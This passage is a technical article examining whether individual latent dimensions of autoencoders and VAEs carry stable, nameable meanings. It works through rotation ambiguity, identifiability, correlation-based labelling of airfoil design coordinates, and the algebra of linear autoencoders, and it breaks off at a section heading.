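# Whether single latent dimensions of an autoencoder have a stable, readable meaning

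## What a latent coordinate is and what is claimed for it

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, the outline of a wing or a fraction of a second of sound, into a short list of numbers called the code. The decoder turns the code back into data of the same kind. Each number in the code is a latent coordinate (many authors write "latent dimension" or "latent"), and all possible codes together make up the latent space.

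The decoder accepts any code, including ones the encoder never produced, so a person can set the numbers by hand and examine the output. Designers, engineers and musicians attach a slider to a coordinate, find that it seems to make a wing thicker or a note louder, and label it "thickness" or "loudness". Anyone who writes such a label assumes several things about the model, and training does not guarantee all of them.

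### The training objective

Write $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the decoder. An input $x$ consists of $d$ numbers and its code $z = f(x)$ of $n$ numbers, with $n$ usually far smaller than $d$; the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), for instance, squeezes the image of a galaxy into 32. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to make the reconstruction error small. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, write it as

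$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The formula compares what goes in with what comes out. No term in it refers to any single coordinate of the code.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds such a term. For every input its encoder produces two numbers per coordinate, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The model then draws the coordinate at random, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The decoder has to work from this blurred code. Training minimises

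$$\text{reconstruction error} \;+\; \beta \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the blurred code lies from a standard Gaussian. The original VAE has $\beta = 1$. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) made $\beta$ an adjustable weight, usually above 1.

A coordinate adds nothing to the KL penalty if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every input, but it then holds only noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Such a coordinate is called inactive. A coordinate that places an input at 2, with $\sigma_j = 0.1$, adds about 3.8 to the penalty for that input. Training keeps a coordinate in use only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than the weighted penalty it adds. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) gave several kinds of VAE 32 coordinates for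 small images of faces, and even the best used only 20 of them. Raising $\beta$ increases the weight of the penalty on every coordinate, and the reconstructed images get worse.

### From coordinate to slider

Researchers use a traversal to find out what a coordinate does. The usual method, described in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), is to encode one real example, move one coordinate from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their encoded values, and decode at each step. Nearly all of a standard Gaussian lies in that range, so training should have exposed the decoder to such values. A slider for a coordinate in a design tool or synthesiser lets the user perform a traversal by hand, and a saved preset is a list of slider values.

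Burgess and colleagues tried this on pictures of a single blurred blob that differed in only two properties, or factors of variation, the blob's horizontal and vertical position. A VAE with $\beta = 1$ spread these two factors over four coordinates. Small steps in the latent space mostly shifted the blob a little, but at some points it jumped, or two blobs appeared. With $\beta = 150$, the model used just two coordinates, and small steps always gave small shifts.

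*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* also uses a cruder variant, which sets all but one coordinate to zero. Some of the galaxy coordinates then produce elongated shapes at various angles, and others produce rounder shapes. According to the book, a coordinate is a product of optimisation and need not match a physical property.

A traversal starts from one example, and a coordinate that thickens one wing may change another wing differently. It also examines only one trained model, so even a clear row of pictures is not evidence of what retraining with a new random seed would produce.

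### Meaning, uniqueness and stability

Someone who says that coordinate 3 "is" thickness may be claiming that it changes one recognisable feature (meaning), that training could not have found any other coordinates (uniqueness), or that a new run will give the same ones (stability). People often conflate these claims, but one can easily be true while another is false.

Suppose the data are drawings of upright rectangles that differ only in width and height. One model has one coordinate for width and one for height. A second model has one coordinate for overall size and one that makes the rectangle taller and narrower. Both models can rebuild every drawing, and all four coordinates are readable, so a readable set of coordinates need not be the only one.

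A linear autoencoder can be trained on just the two side lengths, varying independently, and allowed to keep a single coordinate. If widths vary more than heights, the best solution is to record width, and this solution is unique apart from sign and scale. If the autoencoder is retrained on a new collection in which heights vary more, the coordinate records height instead. The coordinate's meaning can therefore change with the data, although the best solution is unique in both cases. Even on unchanged data, a training run may stop short of the best solution and end at a different one.

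A coordinate can be stable without having a clear meaning. If every wide rectangle in the collection is also dark, repeated training runs may all produce one coordinate that changes width and shade together, and a user who labels it "width" will miss the change in shade. A related problem occurs in principal component analysis, the standard linear method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Moran and Aragam (2025) note in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

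Observed stability across training runs does not prove that a latent representation is unique. In *Compact representation of transonic airfoil buffet flows with observable-augmented machine learning* (2025), an aerodynamic autoencoder arranged its codes in a similar two-winged shape for three different seeds. This is encouraging, but a fourth run could still differ.

### How two runs can differ

Training does not determine a unique code, because we can apply any invertible map $r$ of the latent space after the encoder and undo it before the decoder without changing any output. The new encoder is $r \circ f$ and the new decoder is $g \circ r^{-1}$. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we should not expect factors to separate unless training further constrains the code.

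The harm this does depends on $r$. Suppose an old model has coordinates $z_1$ for width and $z_2$ for height, both in standard deviations from the average, and a user has saved the setting (2, 1), which gives a very wide and slightly tall rectangle. The table shows what the new decoder draws when the user loads the same two numbers.

| Difference between the runs | New code for the rectangle $(z_1, z_2)$ | Width and height that the saved (2, 1) now gives |
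|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | $(-z_1,\; z_2)$ | (−2, 1): very narrow |
| Reordering | $(z_2,\; z_1)$ | (1, 2): slightly wide, very tall |
| Rescaling | $(4z_1,\; z_2)$ | (0.5, 1): barely wider than average |
| Rotation by 45° | $((z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2,\; (z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2)$ | (0.7, 2.1): slightly wide, very tall |
| General linear mixing | $(z_1+z_2,\; z_2)$ | (1, 1): slightly large all round |
| Nonlinear re-parameterisation | a rotation by 40° for each unit of distance from the centre | about (1, −2): slightly wide, very flat |

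If the latent coordinates are sign-flipped, reordered or rescaled, each slider still controls one feature. The user can make the old presets work again by reversing the slider's direction, relabelling it or changing its range.

After the rotation, neither slider controls width alone. Width is still a latent direction, and the user can widen the rectangle without changing its height by raising the first slider and lowering the second by the same amount. A single matrix, called an adapter, converts all the old presets.

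A matrix also undoes general linear mixing, but here the properties that determine a coordinate's value can differ from those that change when it is moved. In the example, the new first coordinate depends on both width and height, so its value alone identifies neither. Yet moving it alone changes only the width, while increasing the second coordinate alone makes the rectangle taller and narrower.

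No matrix can undo the change in the last row. Near the centre, the sliders behave almost as before, but further out they have swapped effects. A gentler nonlinear change transforms each coordinate separately, for example by replacing $z_1$ with $z_1^3$. The width slider then still changes only width, but in uneven steps.

A plain autoencoder with flexible enough networks allows every transformation in the table. The VAE's fixed Gaussian prior rules out some of them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) explains that, among linear transformations, rescaling would change the standard Gaussian but rotation would not. A rotation can still increase the VAE's loss, however, because the VAE adds noise to each coordinate separately. Brito, Rios and colleagues' *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) shows that sign flips and reorderings change neither the reconstruction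 error nor the KL term, so longer training will not determine the coordinates' signs or order.

Brito and colleagues also measured how much two codes can differ while carrying the same information. They trained one VAE on clips of human motion with two separate input layers and fed both layers identical clips. Comparing the codes directly, they matched a clip to its own twin in only 5.9 to 17.7 per cent of cases across three seeds. After they fitted a linear map on some 21,000 pairs, the figure for new clips rose above 99.6 per cent. The two codes came from one model rather than two training runs, but the ambiguity is of the same kind. Because of this ambiguity, a test on the whole code does not test any single coordinate. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves for the linear case that a predictor with access to all coordinates loses nothing under a rotation,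 though any one coordinate may lose its predictive power.

### Disentanglement and identifiability

Researchers have two words for what a slider needs. Disentanglement is the property that each coordinate follows one factor of variation and little else. That is close to the definition that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, call intuitive and trace to work by Yoshua Bengio and others, but several definitions compete. Ridgeway and Mozer's *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) separates three qualities:

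- modularity: each coordinate conveys information about at most one factor;
- compactness: only one or a few coordinates carry a given factor;
- explicitness: one can recover the factor's value precisely from the code, ideally by a simple calculation.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, found general agreement on modularity and open disagreement on compactness. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) treats modularity and explicitness as the defining properties. Higgins and colleagues' own definition requires a separate block of the code for each way the world can change, such as an object moving or changing colour. It allows any choice of axes within a block, so a model can satisfy it with a "colour" block of three coordinates, none of which means anything alone. Rotation in three dimensions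 must stay in one block under this definition, because the order of turns about different axes matters and the rotation therefore cannot be split into separate turns about three axes.

The most direct requirement for a slider is restrictiveness, defined in Shu and colleagues' *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), which means that moving the coordinate changes one factor and no other. A coordinate can be restrictive without being modular. For example, moving the first coordinate in the linear-mixing row above changes only width, although the coordinate's value also depends on height.

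Moran and Aragam give a stricter definition. A code is disentangled if, after some reordering, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of one true factor. This allows coordinates to be reordered, flipped in sign, rescaled or individually distorted, but not rotated or otherwise mixed together. Galperin and Köthe go further and count stability under repeated training as part of disentanglement. By their measure, tuned VAEs reproduced at most 16 of 32 coordinates from one random seed to another.

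Identifiability is the property that the data and the model's assumptions fix the coordinates, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds. Take any two encoders $f$ and $f'$ that belong to optimal solutions for the same data distribution. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a family $\mathcal{H}$ of transformations, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

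$$\lVert f - h \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

A representation is statistically identifiable if all optimal encoders match one another, and structurally identifiable if the same kind of match also holds between each encoder and the true factors behind the data.

Whether individual coordinates are preserved depends on $\mathcal{H}$. If it contains only sign flips and reorderings, each coordinate is preserved, though its number or direction may change. If it contains all rotations, a model can be proved identifiable even if none of its individual coordinates is preserved. Some ambiguity always remains because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, nothing determines whether a coordinate for horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. Galperin and Köthe recall the proof that data alone cannot determine the coordinates. Khemakhem and colleagues' *Variational Autoencoders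 and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows that, with extra assumptions, the original factors can be recovered up to a linear map and a nonlinear transformation of each coordinate. Under stricter conditions, the linear map reduces to a reordering. A person must still judge what each coordinate means, since "size", in Moran and Aragam's example, may be physical size, file size or population size.

### A new seed and new data

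Retraining an autoencoder with a new seed keeps the data the same but changes the starting weights and usually the order in which training presents the data. *SALVE* (2025) varied both in ten autoencoders, and each learned a distinct set of latent axes. *Autoencoders vs. Numerical Analysis–Informed Manifold Learning for Navier–Stokes Flows* (2026) changed only the starting weights, a hundred times, which isolates their effect. *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026) had to leave one of its autoencoders out of its controlled comparison because nobody had recorded the seed.

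Changing the training data can change the best solution itself. Nelson and colleagues' definition compares solutions for one data distribution, so even a perfect identifiability result does not cover a model retrained with new wings or new recordings. A VAE's Gaussian prior keeps the scale fixed from seed to seed, but it can change the scale when the data change, because one unit on the slider corresponds roughly to one standard deviation of the feature in the training data. If the new rectangles vary twice as much in width, the saved value 2 draws a rectangle about twice as far from the average as before, even if the axis has not turned.

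## An airfoil design model with coordinates for thickness and camber

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Its chord is the straight line from its front (leading) edge to its rear (trailing) edge. Its maximum thickness is the greatest distance between the upper and lower surfaces. A midline runs halfway between those surfaces, and its greatest height above the chord is the maximum camber. In *Towards Universal Parameterization*, Swannet, Varriale and Doan (2024) trained a VAE on airfoil outlines without measurements of either property. One of its latent coordinates mainly controlled thickness, and another mainly controlled camber. They examined the coordinates again, with more properties and other statistics, in *Latent Space Correlation for Interpretable Airfoil Parameterization Using Variational Autoencoders* (2024).

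### Data and training

Swannet and colleagues used 1,619 airfoils from the public UIUC database. They described each outline by 199 points at fixed positions along the chord, so the network needed only the height of each point. In a principal component analysis, three linear directions held most of the variation and two more added detail. They gave the VAE eight coordinates, $z_0$ to $z_7$, and relied on the KL penalty to make any surplus ones inactive.

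An automatic search could not choose $\beta$, because it would have picked zero, the value that gives the lowest loss. The researchers instead trained models over a range of values and settled on $4.83 \times 10^{-7}$, just below the point at which the weighted penalty grows as large as the reconstruction error. This number looks negligible beside the $\beta$ of 150 in the blob experiment, but the scales differ. The reconstruction error here is an average of very small squared errors over $n = 199$ points. An ordinary VAE with $\beta = 1$ that assumes Gaussian errors of standard deviation $s$ at each point minimises

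$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 + \mathrm{KL}, \qquad\text{which is proportional to}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Setting $2s^2/n$ equal to the chosen $\beta$ gives $s \approx 0.007$, so the Delft model is close to an ordinary VAE that tolerates reconstruction errors of about 0.7 per cent of the chord.

Swannet and colleagues say they chose this model because it produced fairly smooth airfoils and captured distinct features in its latent space. They therefore selected partly for readable coordinates, and a model chosen without inspecting its latent space might have less readable ones.

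### What the traversals show

For the traversals, the researchers started from the average code and moved one coordinate at a time to two standard deviations either side of its mean. Raising $z_3$ makes the airfoil thicker, $z_4$ changes its camber, and $z_7$ moves the thickest point forwards or backwards. The other active coordinates are harder to name. $z_0$ changes the roundness of the nose and the curve of the upper surface, $z_1$ bends the midline into an S-shape, and $z_2$ makes subtle changes to the angles at the two ends. Moving $z_5$ or $z_6$ has no visible effect.

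To check whether these effects depend on starting from the average airfoil, the researchers repeated the measurements with the other seven coordinates set at random, and the relationships hardly changed. According to the formula in the first paper, those seven values come only from the upper half of their range, but the second paper repeats the check with 500 codes drawn from the whole range. Across these codes, $z_3$ has a correlation of 0.95 with maximum thickness, and $z_4$ has a correlation of 0.96 with maximum camber. This is good evidence that the two labels apply to many airfoils, not just the average one.

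The labels have a limited range. Far from the mean, the decoder produces jagged surfaces, which the researchers smooth by fitting a curve through the points. It also reconstructs rare shapes poorly, such as the cross-sections of turbine and propeller blades with thick trailing edges.

### Labelling coordinates with a correlation matrix

The researchers use a correlation matrix instead of visual judgement. They compute properties such as thickness, camber and leading-edge radius (the roundness of the nose) for every generated airfoil, and correlate each property with each coordinate. A designer can then label each coordinate with the property that has the largest entry for it. The two Delft papers show how much these labels depend on the calculation.

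| Coordinate and property | Weighted correlation (first paper) | Pearson correlation (second paper) |
|---|---|---|
| $z_3$, maximum thickness | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| $z_3$, leading-edge radius | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| $z_4$, maximum camber | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| $z_4$, leading-edge angle | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| $z_0$, leading-edge radius | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| $z_6$, leading-edge radius | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Someone who labelled the coordinates from the weighted matrix alone would call $z_3$ "leading-edge radius" and $z_4$ "leading-edge angle". They would also give $z_6$ a confident label, although the paper's text describes $z_6$ as redundant.

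The weights explain the 0.99. For each coordinate, Swannet and colleagues measured the relative change $\delta$ that a traversal causes in each property, and then rescaled these changes to run from 0 to 1:

$$w = \frac{\delta - \min \delta}{\max \delta - \min \delta}.$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the properties for that one coordinate, so the property that changes most always receives a weight of 1, however little it changes. Suppose that moving $z_6$ across its range alters the leading-edge radius by 0.1% and everything else by less. If the radius changes steadily, its correlation is close to 1, and so is its weighted score. The property that changes least always receives a weight of 0, and every column of the published matrix does contain a zero. The researchers noticed that the radius scored higher than thickness for $z_3$, which contradicted the plots, and suggested trying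 a different normalisation.

The second paper uses the plain Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its values make sense if the researchers pooled the shapes from all eight traversals. In the pooled set, the large changes in radius from the other coordinates hide the tiny effect of $z_6$. If so, a squared correlation gives roughly the share of a property's variation that a coordinate accounts for. For thickness, that share is about 88 per cent for $z_3$ and 8 per cent for $z_1$.

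Rank correlations, which compare only the order of values, make strong and weak relationships harder to tell apart on the same traversals. Spearman's coefficient for $z_3$ and thickness is 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the 500 random codes, while the coefficient for $z_7$ and thickness is 0.33, compared with 0.14. Pooling can explain the low figure for $z_3$, because seven eighths of the pooled shapes have the same value of $z_3$, and with so many ties the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.57 even for a perfect relationship. Weak relationships probably get higher coefficients because ranks ignore the size of a change, so a small but steady effect counts for more. Swannet and colleagues found that rank correlations on traversal data overestimate the links between coordinates and properties, and relied on the Pearson figures instead.

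Even when the matrix is sound, a person still has to choose a name for each coordinate. In the second paper, the largest entry for $z_3$ is 0.96, for the lift-curve slope, which is how quickly lift rises as the airfoil tilts into the wind. An aerodynamicist could reasonably name $z_3$ after that slope. The choice also depends on which properties were measured, since the matrix cannot show correlations with any others.

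### The two inactive coordinates

The model describes airfoils with six numbers, since $z_5$ and $z_6$ are inactive. Swannet and colleagues found that fixing both at their mean values did not affect the reconstructions, which is the most direct evidence that the decoder does not use them.

The researchers also tried to identify inactive coordinates without using the decoder. An unused coordinate should hold only Gaussian noise, so they computed the error between each coordinate's distribution and a Gaussian. The two inactive coordinates had the lowest errors, 0.80 and 2.03, but the active $z_2$ was next at 6.04, and no theory gives a threshold for separating the two groups. The size of the error also doesn't reflect a coordinate's importance. The error for $z_4$ is about a tenth of that for $z_0$, yet $z_4$ changes the airfoil far more. A feature with a Gaussian distribution in the data could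 make a useful coordinate look inactive, and the researchers treat the test as an indication only.

### Entanglement or geometry

The thickness slider also changes the nose and the trailing edge. In their first paper, Swannet and colleagues argue that this does not indicate poor disentanglement, because geometry links the properties of an airfoil.

Scaling an airfoil's thickness also changes its leading-edge radius and its wedge angle, the angle at which the two surfaces meet at the back. Close to the leading edge, the distance $y$ from the midline to the surface follows $y \approx \sqrt{2rx}$, where $r$ is the leading-edge radius and $x$ is the distance from the front. If a designer multiplies $y$ by $k$ everywhere, the radius grows by a factor of $k^2$, so an airfoil that is 20 per cent thicker has a 44 per cent larger radius. The wedge angle grows by roughly 20 per cent. Under any measure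 that has thickness, radius and wedge angle as three separate factors, the thickness coordinate will count as entangled, even if it only scales thickness.

Scaling is only one way to thicken an airfoil. A designer can also thicken the middle without changing the ends. The Delft model can do something similar, since raising $z_1$ makes the airfoil slightly thicker and sharpens its trailing edge. Thickness is therefore a single factor of variation only if someone specifies what else should stay the same.

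The researchers support their argument with a matrix of correlations among the properties. In the first paper, thickness has a correlation of 0.63 with leading-edge radius and 0.65 with wedge angle. If the properties were measured on generated airfoils, this evidence is partly circular, because any mixing of properties by the model's coordinates contributes to the correlations. In the second paper's appendix, the correlation between thickness and radius is 0.51 in both the traversals and the 500 random codes, but the correlation between thickness and wedge angle falls from 0.47 in the traversals to 0.06 in the random codes. The link with radius therefore looks robust, while the link with wedge angle depends on how the shapes were sampled. Measuring both correlations on the original 1,619 airfoils would be a fairer test.

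Scaling the distances from the midline does not move the midline, so geometry does not explain why $z_3$ correlates with maximum camber (0.25 in the traversals and 0.13 in the random codes). $z_3$ does encode a small amount of camber, and a designer who needs constant camber has to correct for it with $z_4$.

### One trained model

The two papers probably analyse the same trained model, so their results are not independent. In both, the thickness coordinate has a mean of 0.519 and a standard deviation of 1.025, the figures for the other coordinates are nearly identical, and each feature has the same coordinate number. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely.

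Neither paper reports results from a second seed. The researchers trained many other networks while searching for an architecture, and a much smaller one performed almost as well, but they describe the coordinates of only one network. Their work shows that coordinates can be meaningful within a model, but not whether another run would produce a single coordinate for thickness or spread thickness over two. The noise that a VAE adds to each coordinate separately tends to favour orderly axes, but only retraining can show whether the same axes return. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on aerodynamic data.

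In a later Delft thesis, *Unlocking the Black Box of Variational Autoencoders for Generative Airfoil Design*, Ullah (2025) searched for short formulas that link the coordinates to geometric features, and then built this search into the training. The latent space changed little, which Ullah attributes to warm starts, where training begins from the weights of an existing model. A model trained this way can be expected to keep its coordinates, so the thesis leaves open whether training from a new seed would produce the same ones.

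### Readable coordinates in other design models

Other engineering models have fewer readable coordinates, or none. In *Deep Concept Identification for Generative Design*, Tsumoto, Yaji and colleagues (2024) used an optimisation program to generate 209 simplified bridges, one for each combination of 11 support arrangements and 19 limits on the amount of material. They trained a variant of the VAE that also sorts designs into clusters, and gave it five coordinates because the reconstruction error stopped improving beyond five.

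The researchers then ran traversals from five representative bridges. Raising $z_1$ moves the highest support point down, raising $z_2$ reduces the amount of material, and raising $z_3$ lowers the centre of the structure. The researchers saw no structural tendency for $z_4$ and $z_5$. These two may well be active, since the error had fallen with each coordinate up to the fifth. If so, they hold information that has no obvious name. The successes came on data that the researchers had made by varying support position and amount of material, so the model had two clean factors to find. The labels are based on visual inspection of one trained model, without correlations.

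Single coordinates can be harder to interpret when the data are more varied. Pastrana (2022), in *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, trained VAEs with ten coordinates on handwritten digits, with design applications in mind. At $\beta = 10$, moving one coordinate in one direction turned an 8 into a 6, and moving it in the other direction turned the 8 into a 3. When Pastrana also gave the encoder and decoder each image's digit label, three coordinates came to control line weight, tilt and width, and the other seven became inactive. The coordinates no longer had to encode which digit it was, so they could encode the handwriting instead. Airfoils may be an easy case because they are all variations on one shape.

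Several recent studies look for meaning in latent directions instead. In *BladeSDF*, Nair, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on 222 turbine blades and fitted a code of 256 numbers to each blade without an encoder. They report that principal directions of these codes, not single coordinates, align with properties such as the blade's taper. This is unsurprising because their training penalty depends only on the length of the code, which a rotation does not change, so it does not favor aligning a property with one coordinate.

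*AeroJEPA* (2026), which models three-dimensional airflow, also relies on directions in the latent space. A linear formula fitted to that space recovers each of four control-surface parameters with an $R^2$ between 0.965 and 0.988, where 1 would be perfect. Moving a code along the fitted direction for one parameter mostly changes that parameter. Because these tests use the whole code, they do not show that a single coordinate holds the information. Fitting the formula also requires known values of the parameters.

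Two studies from 2025 do not rely on latent dimensions becoming meaningful unaided. *Flow Battery Manifold Design with Heterogeneous Inputs Through Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) covers the channels that distribute fluid in a battery, and uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained without reconstruction. It describes the network's eight latent variables as controls with no interpretable meaning of their own, and links them to visible features and performance only afterwards. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) uses extra information during training to tie the first few coordinates to known factors, while the remaining coordinates stay mixed. The meaning of those first coordinates is assigned in advance rather than discovered from outlines alone.

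### What designers learn from unnamed coordinates

In all these studies, researchers judge readability from their own side. Chaudhari and Selva, in *Evaluating Designer Learning and Performance in Interactive Deep Generative Design* (2023), tested what users learn. They recruited 42 engineering students to design a flat lattice of links between nine points, with the goal of making it vertically stiff while using little material.

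The students worked with a conditional VAE that was trained on 21,444 lattices and had ten features. Five were semantic features that counted visible elements: horizontal lines, vertical lines, diagonals, triangles and three-armed nodes. The other five were abstract latent coordinates. An abstract feature with no effect would be impossible to learn, so the researchers added a training term that tied one abstract coordinate to stiffness and another to the amount of material.

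Every student completed three eight-minute tasks: drawing lattices by hand, adjusting features one at a time, and choosing a step size and then letting an algorithm adjust the features. Chaudhari and Selva reversed the order of the tasks for about half of the group. They split the ten features at random between the two feature-based tasks, five to each. After each feature-based task, students answered 20 questions about whether increasing a given feature would raise, lower or barely change stiffness or material.

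Students answered more accurately about horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines than about the two abstract coordinates that had been tied to the objectives. The difference was moderate (Cohen's $d$, the gap in standard deviations, was 0.54, with $p < 0.001$). Students also did better on those three line counts than on triangles and three-armed nodes ($d = 0.69$), which are also visible features but have little effect on stiffness. Chaudhari and Selva conclude that semantic features are easier to learn only when performance depends on them.

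Automation did not help students learn. Those who had let the algorithm adjust the features answered less accurately about vertical lines ($d = 0.40$, $p = 0.03$), with weaker evidence of the same effect for horizontal lines ($p = 0.08$). The algorithm more often produced a lattice that was better than its starting point on both objectives, but drawing by hand improved the range of designs more overall.

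The experiment gives some support to designers' efforts to name sliders. The students were not experts in such lattices, but an engineering student may guess that vertical lines add vertical stiffness before touching a slider. The semantic features also differed from the abstract ones in more than their names, since a person can count lines on the screen. A more direct test of labelling would give two groups the same latent coordinate and show a name such as "thickness" to only one group.

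## Why the axes of a linear autoencoder are arbitrary

The Delft papers do not show whether a second training run would find the same coordinates. For a linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, we can answer this with algebra, without training a model.

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and the decoder each multiply by a matrix and do nothing else. Let $x$ be an input, written as its difference from the average input. The encoder $E$ gives the code $z = Ex$, the decoder $D$ gives the reconstruction $DEx$, and training minimises the sum of $\lVert x - DEx \rVert^2$ over the data. Now take any invertible square matrix $A$ with one row for each latent coordinate, and replace $E$ by $AE$ and $D$ by $DA^{-1}$. The new reconstruction is

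$$(DA^{-1})(AE)x = D(A^{-1}A)Ex = DEx .$$

Both models give the same output for every input, including inputs outside the training data, so neither more data nor longer training can favour one over the other. They differ only in their codes, since the second model stores $Az$ where the first stores $z$. With eight coordinates, as in the Delft model, $A$ has 64 entries that the reconstruction error does not determine.

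The error does determine which subspace the autoencoder finds. With two coordinates, this subspace is a flat sheet through the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation one at a time, each at right angles to the earlier ones. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) recalls a classical theorem that the best product $DE$ projects the data onto the subspace spanned by the first few of these directions. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that the autoencoder need not find PCA's axes within this subspace, or even axes at right angles.

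PCA's equations allow the same freedom. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* notes that multiplying PCA's scores (the code) by an invertible matrix and its loadings (the decoder) by the inverse leaves their product unchanged. PCA removes this freedom with extra requirements, such as uncorrelated coordinates, which a plain autoencoder lacks. Plaut (2018) explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that, as a result, the autoencoder's coordinates are generally correlated, not ordered by importance, and not nested. Adding a third component to PCA leaves the first two unchanged, whereas adding a third coordinate to an autoencoder requires new training, which can change all of them.

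### One set of rectangles, two sets of sliders

Suppose a file stores upright rectangles that share a centre and are on average 50 mm wide and 30 mm high. It records each one as the positions of its left, right, bottom and top edges, so $x$ holds four numbers. Opposite edges always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so two latent coordinates are enough for perfect reconstruction. One model that achieves it is

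$$E = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \tfrac12 E^{\top}.$$

Its first coordinate is the extra width in millimetres and its second is the extra height. A second model uses the same code rotated by 45 degrees:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Width-and-height model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise slider 1 by 10 | 10 mm wider | 7.1 mm wider and 7.1 mm taller |
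| Raise slider 2 by 10 | 10 mm taller | 7.1 mm narrower and 7.1 mm taller |
| Code of a 58 × 24 mm rectangle | (8, −6) | (1.4, −9.9) |
| Rectangle drawn from the saved setting (8, −6) | 58 × 24 mm | 59.9 × 31.4 mm |

If a designer saved the code (8, −6) for a wide, flat rectangle, the rotated model decodes it as a rectangle of more than average height. Applying $A$ to the saved code gives (1.4, −9.9), which the rotated model decodes as the original rectangle.

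Real training runs do end at different matrices $A$. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed, 2026) trained a plain linear autoencoder seven times on 10,000 points generated from a stretched, tilted three-dimensional cloud. The autoencoder had three coordinates, so the runs could differ only in their axes. The pattern associated with the first coordinate came reasonably close to the first principal axis in two of the seven runs, and the patterns for the second and third coordinates often did not match the second and third principal axes.

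### What weight penalties remove

Many training programs add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay or $L_2$ regularisation:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert E \rVert^2 + \lVert D \rVert^2\right),$$

where $\lVert E \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $E$. Kunin and colleagues start with one input number and one coordinate. The encoder multiplies by $e$, the decoder by $d$, and reconstruction is perfect whenever $ed = 1$, for example with 4 and ¼ or with 10 and 0.1. The penalty $e^2 + d^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal, so only two solutions remain, one positive and one negative. Both weights have a size slightly below 1, because the penalty also shrinks the reconstruction a little.

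For the rectangles, the squared entries add up to 4 in the encoder and 1 in the decoder, for a total of 5. Dividing the code by $\sqrt2$ and multiplying the decoder by $\sqrt2$ lowers the total to 4, the minimum for perfect reconstruction. Replacing the first coordinate of this rescaled code with the sum of the two coordinates raises the total to 6, but rotating the rescaled code by 45 degrees, or any other angle, keeps the total at 4.

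Kunin and colleagues proved that, in general, equal penalties on all the weights reduce the allowed changes of coordinates from any invertible matrix to rotations and reflections. With eight coordinates, that still leaves 28 independent angles. The penalties give the coordinates a definite scale and stop them slanting towards one another, but a coordinate that changes width alone is no more likely than one that changes width and height together.

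Plaut trained a linear autoencoder with 16 coordinates on 60,000 handwritten digits. The decoder's columns looked nothing like the principal axes. But a singular value decomposition of the decoder, which yields perpendicular directions in order of strength, gave 16 directions that approximately matched PCA's, seven of them with the opposite sign. Plaut offered a proof that this always works but later withdrew it as erroneous. Kunin and colleagues traced the match to weight decay in Plaut's code. This penalty shrinks weak directions more than strong ones, and the resulting differences in length allow the decomposition to separate them. When Kunin and colleagues trained linear autoencoders on digits with and without penalties, they could recover the principal axes from the decoder only if the encoder and decoder were penalised separately.

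A user can therefore calculate the principal axes after training, even though the latent dimensions do not align with them. Without weight decay, running PCA on the reconstructions also recovers these axes, because the reconstructions are the same for every $A$.

### Unequal penalties and ordered dropout

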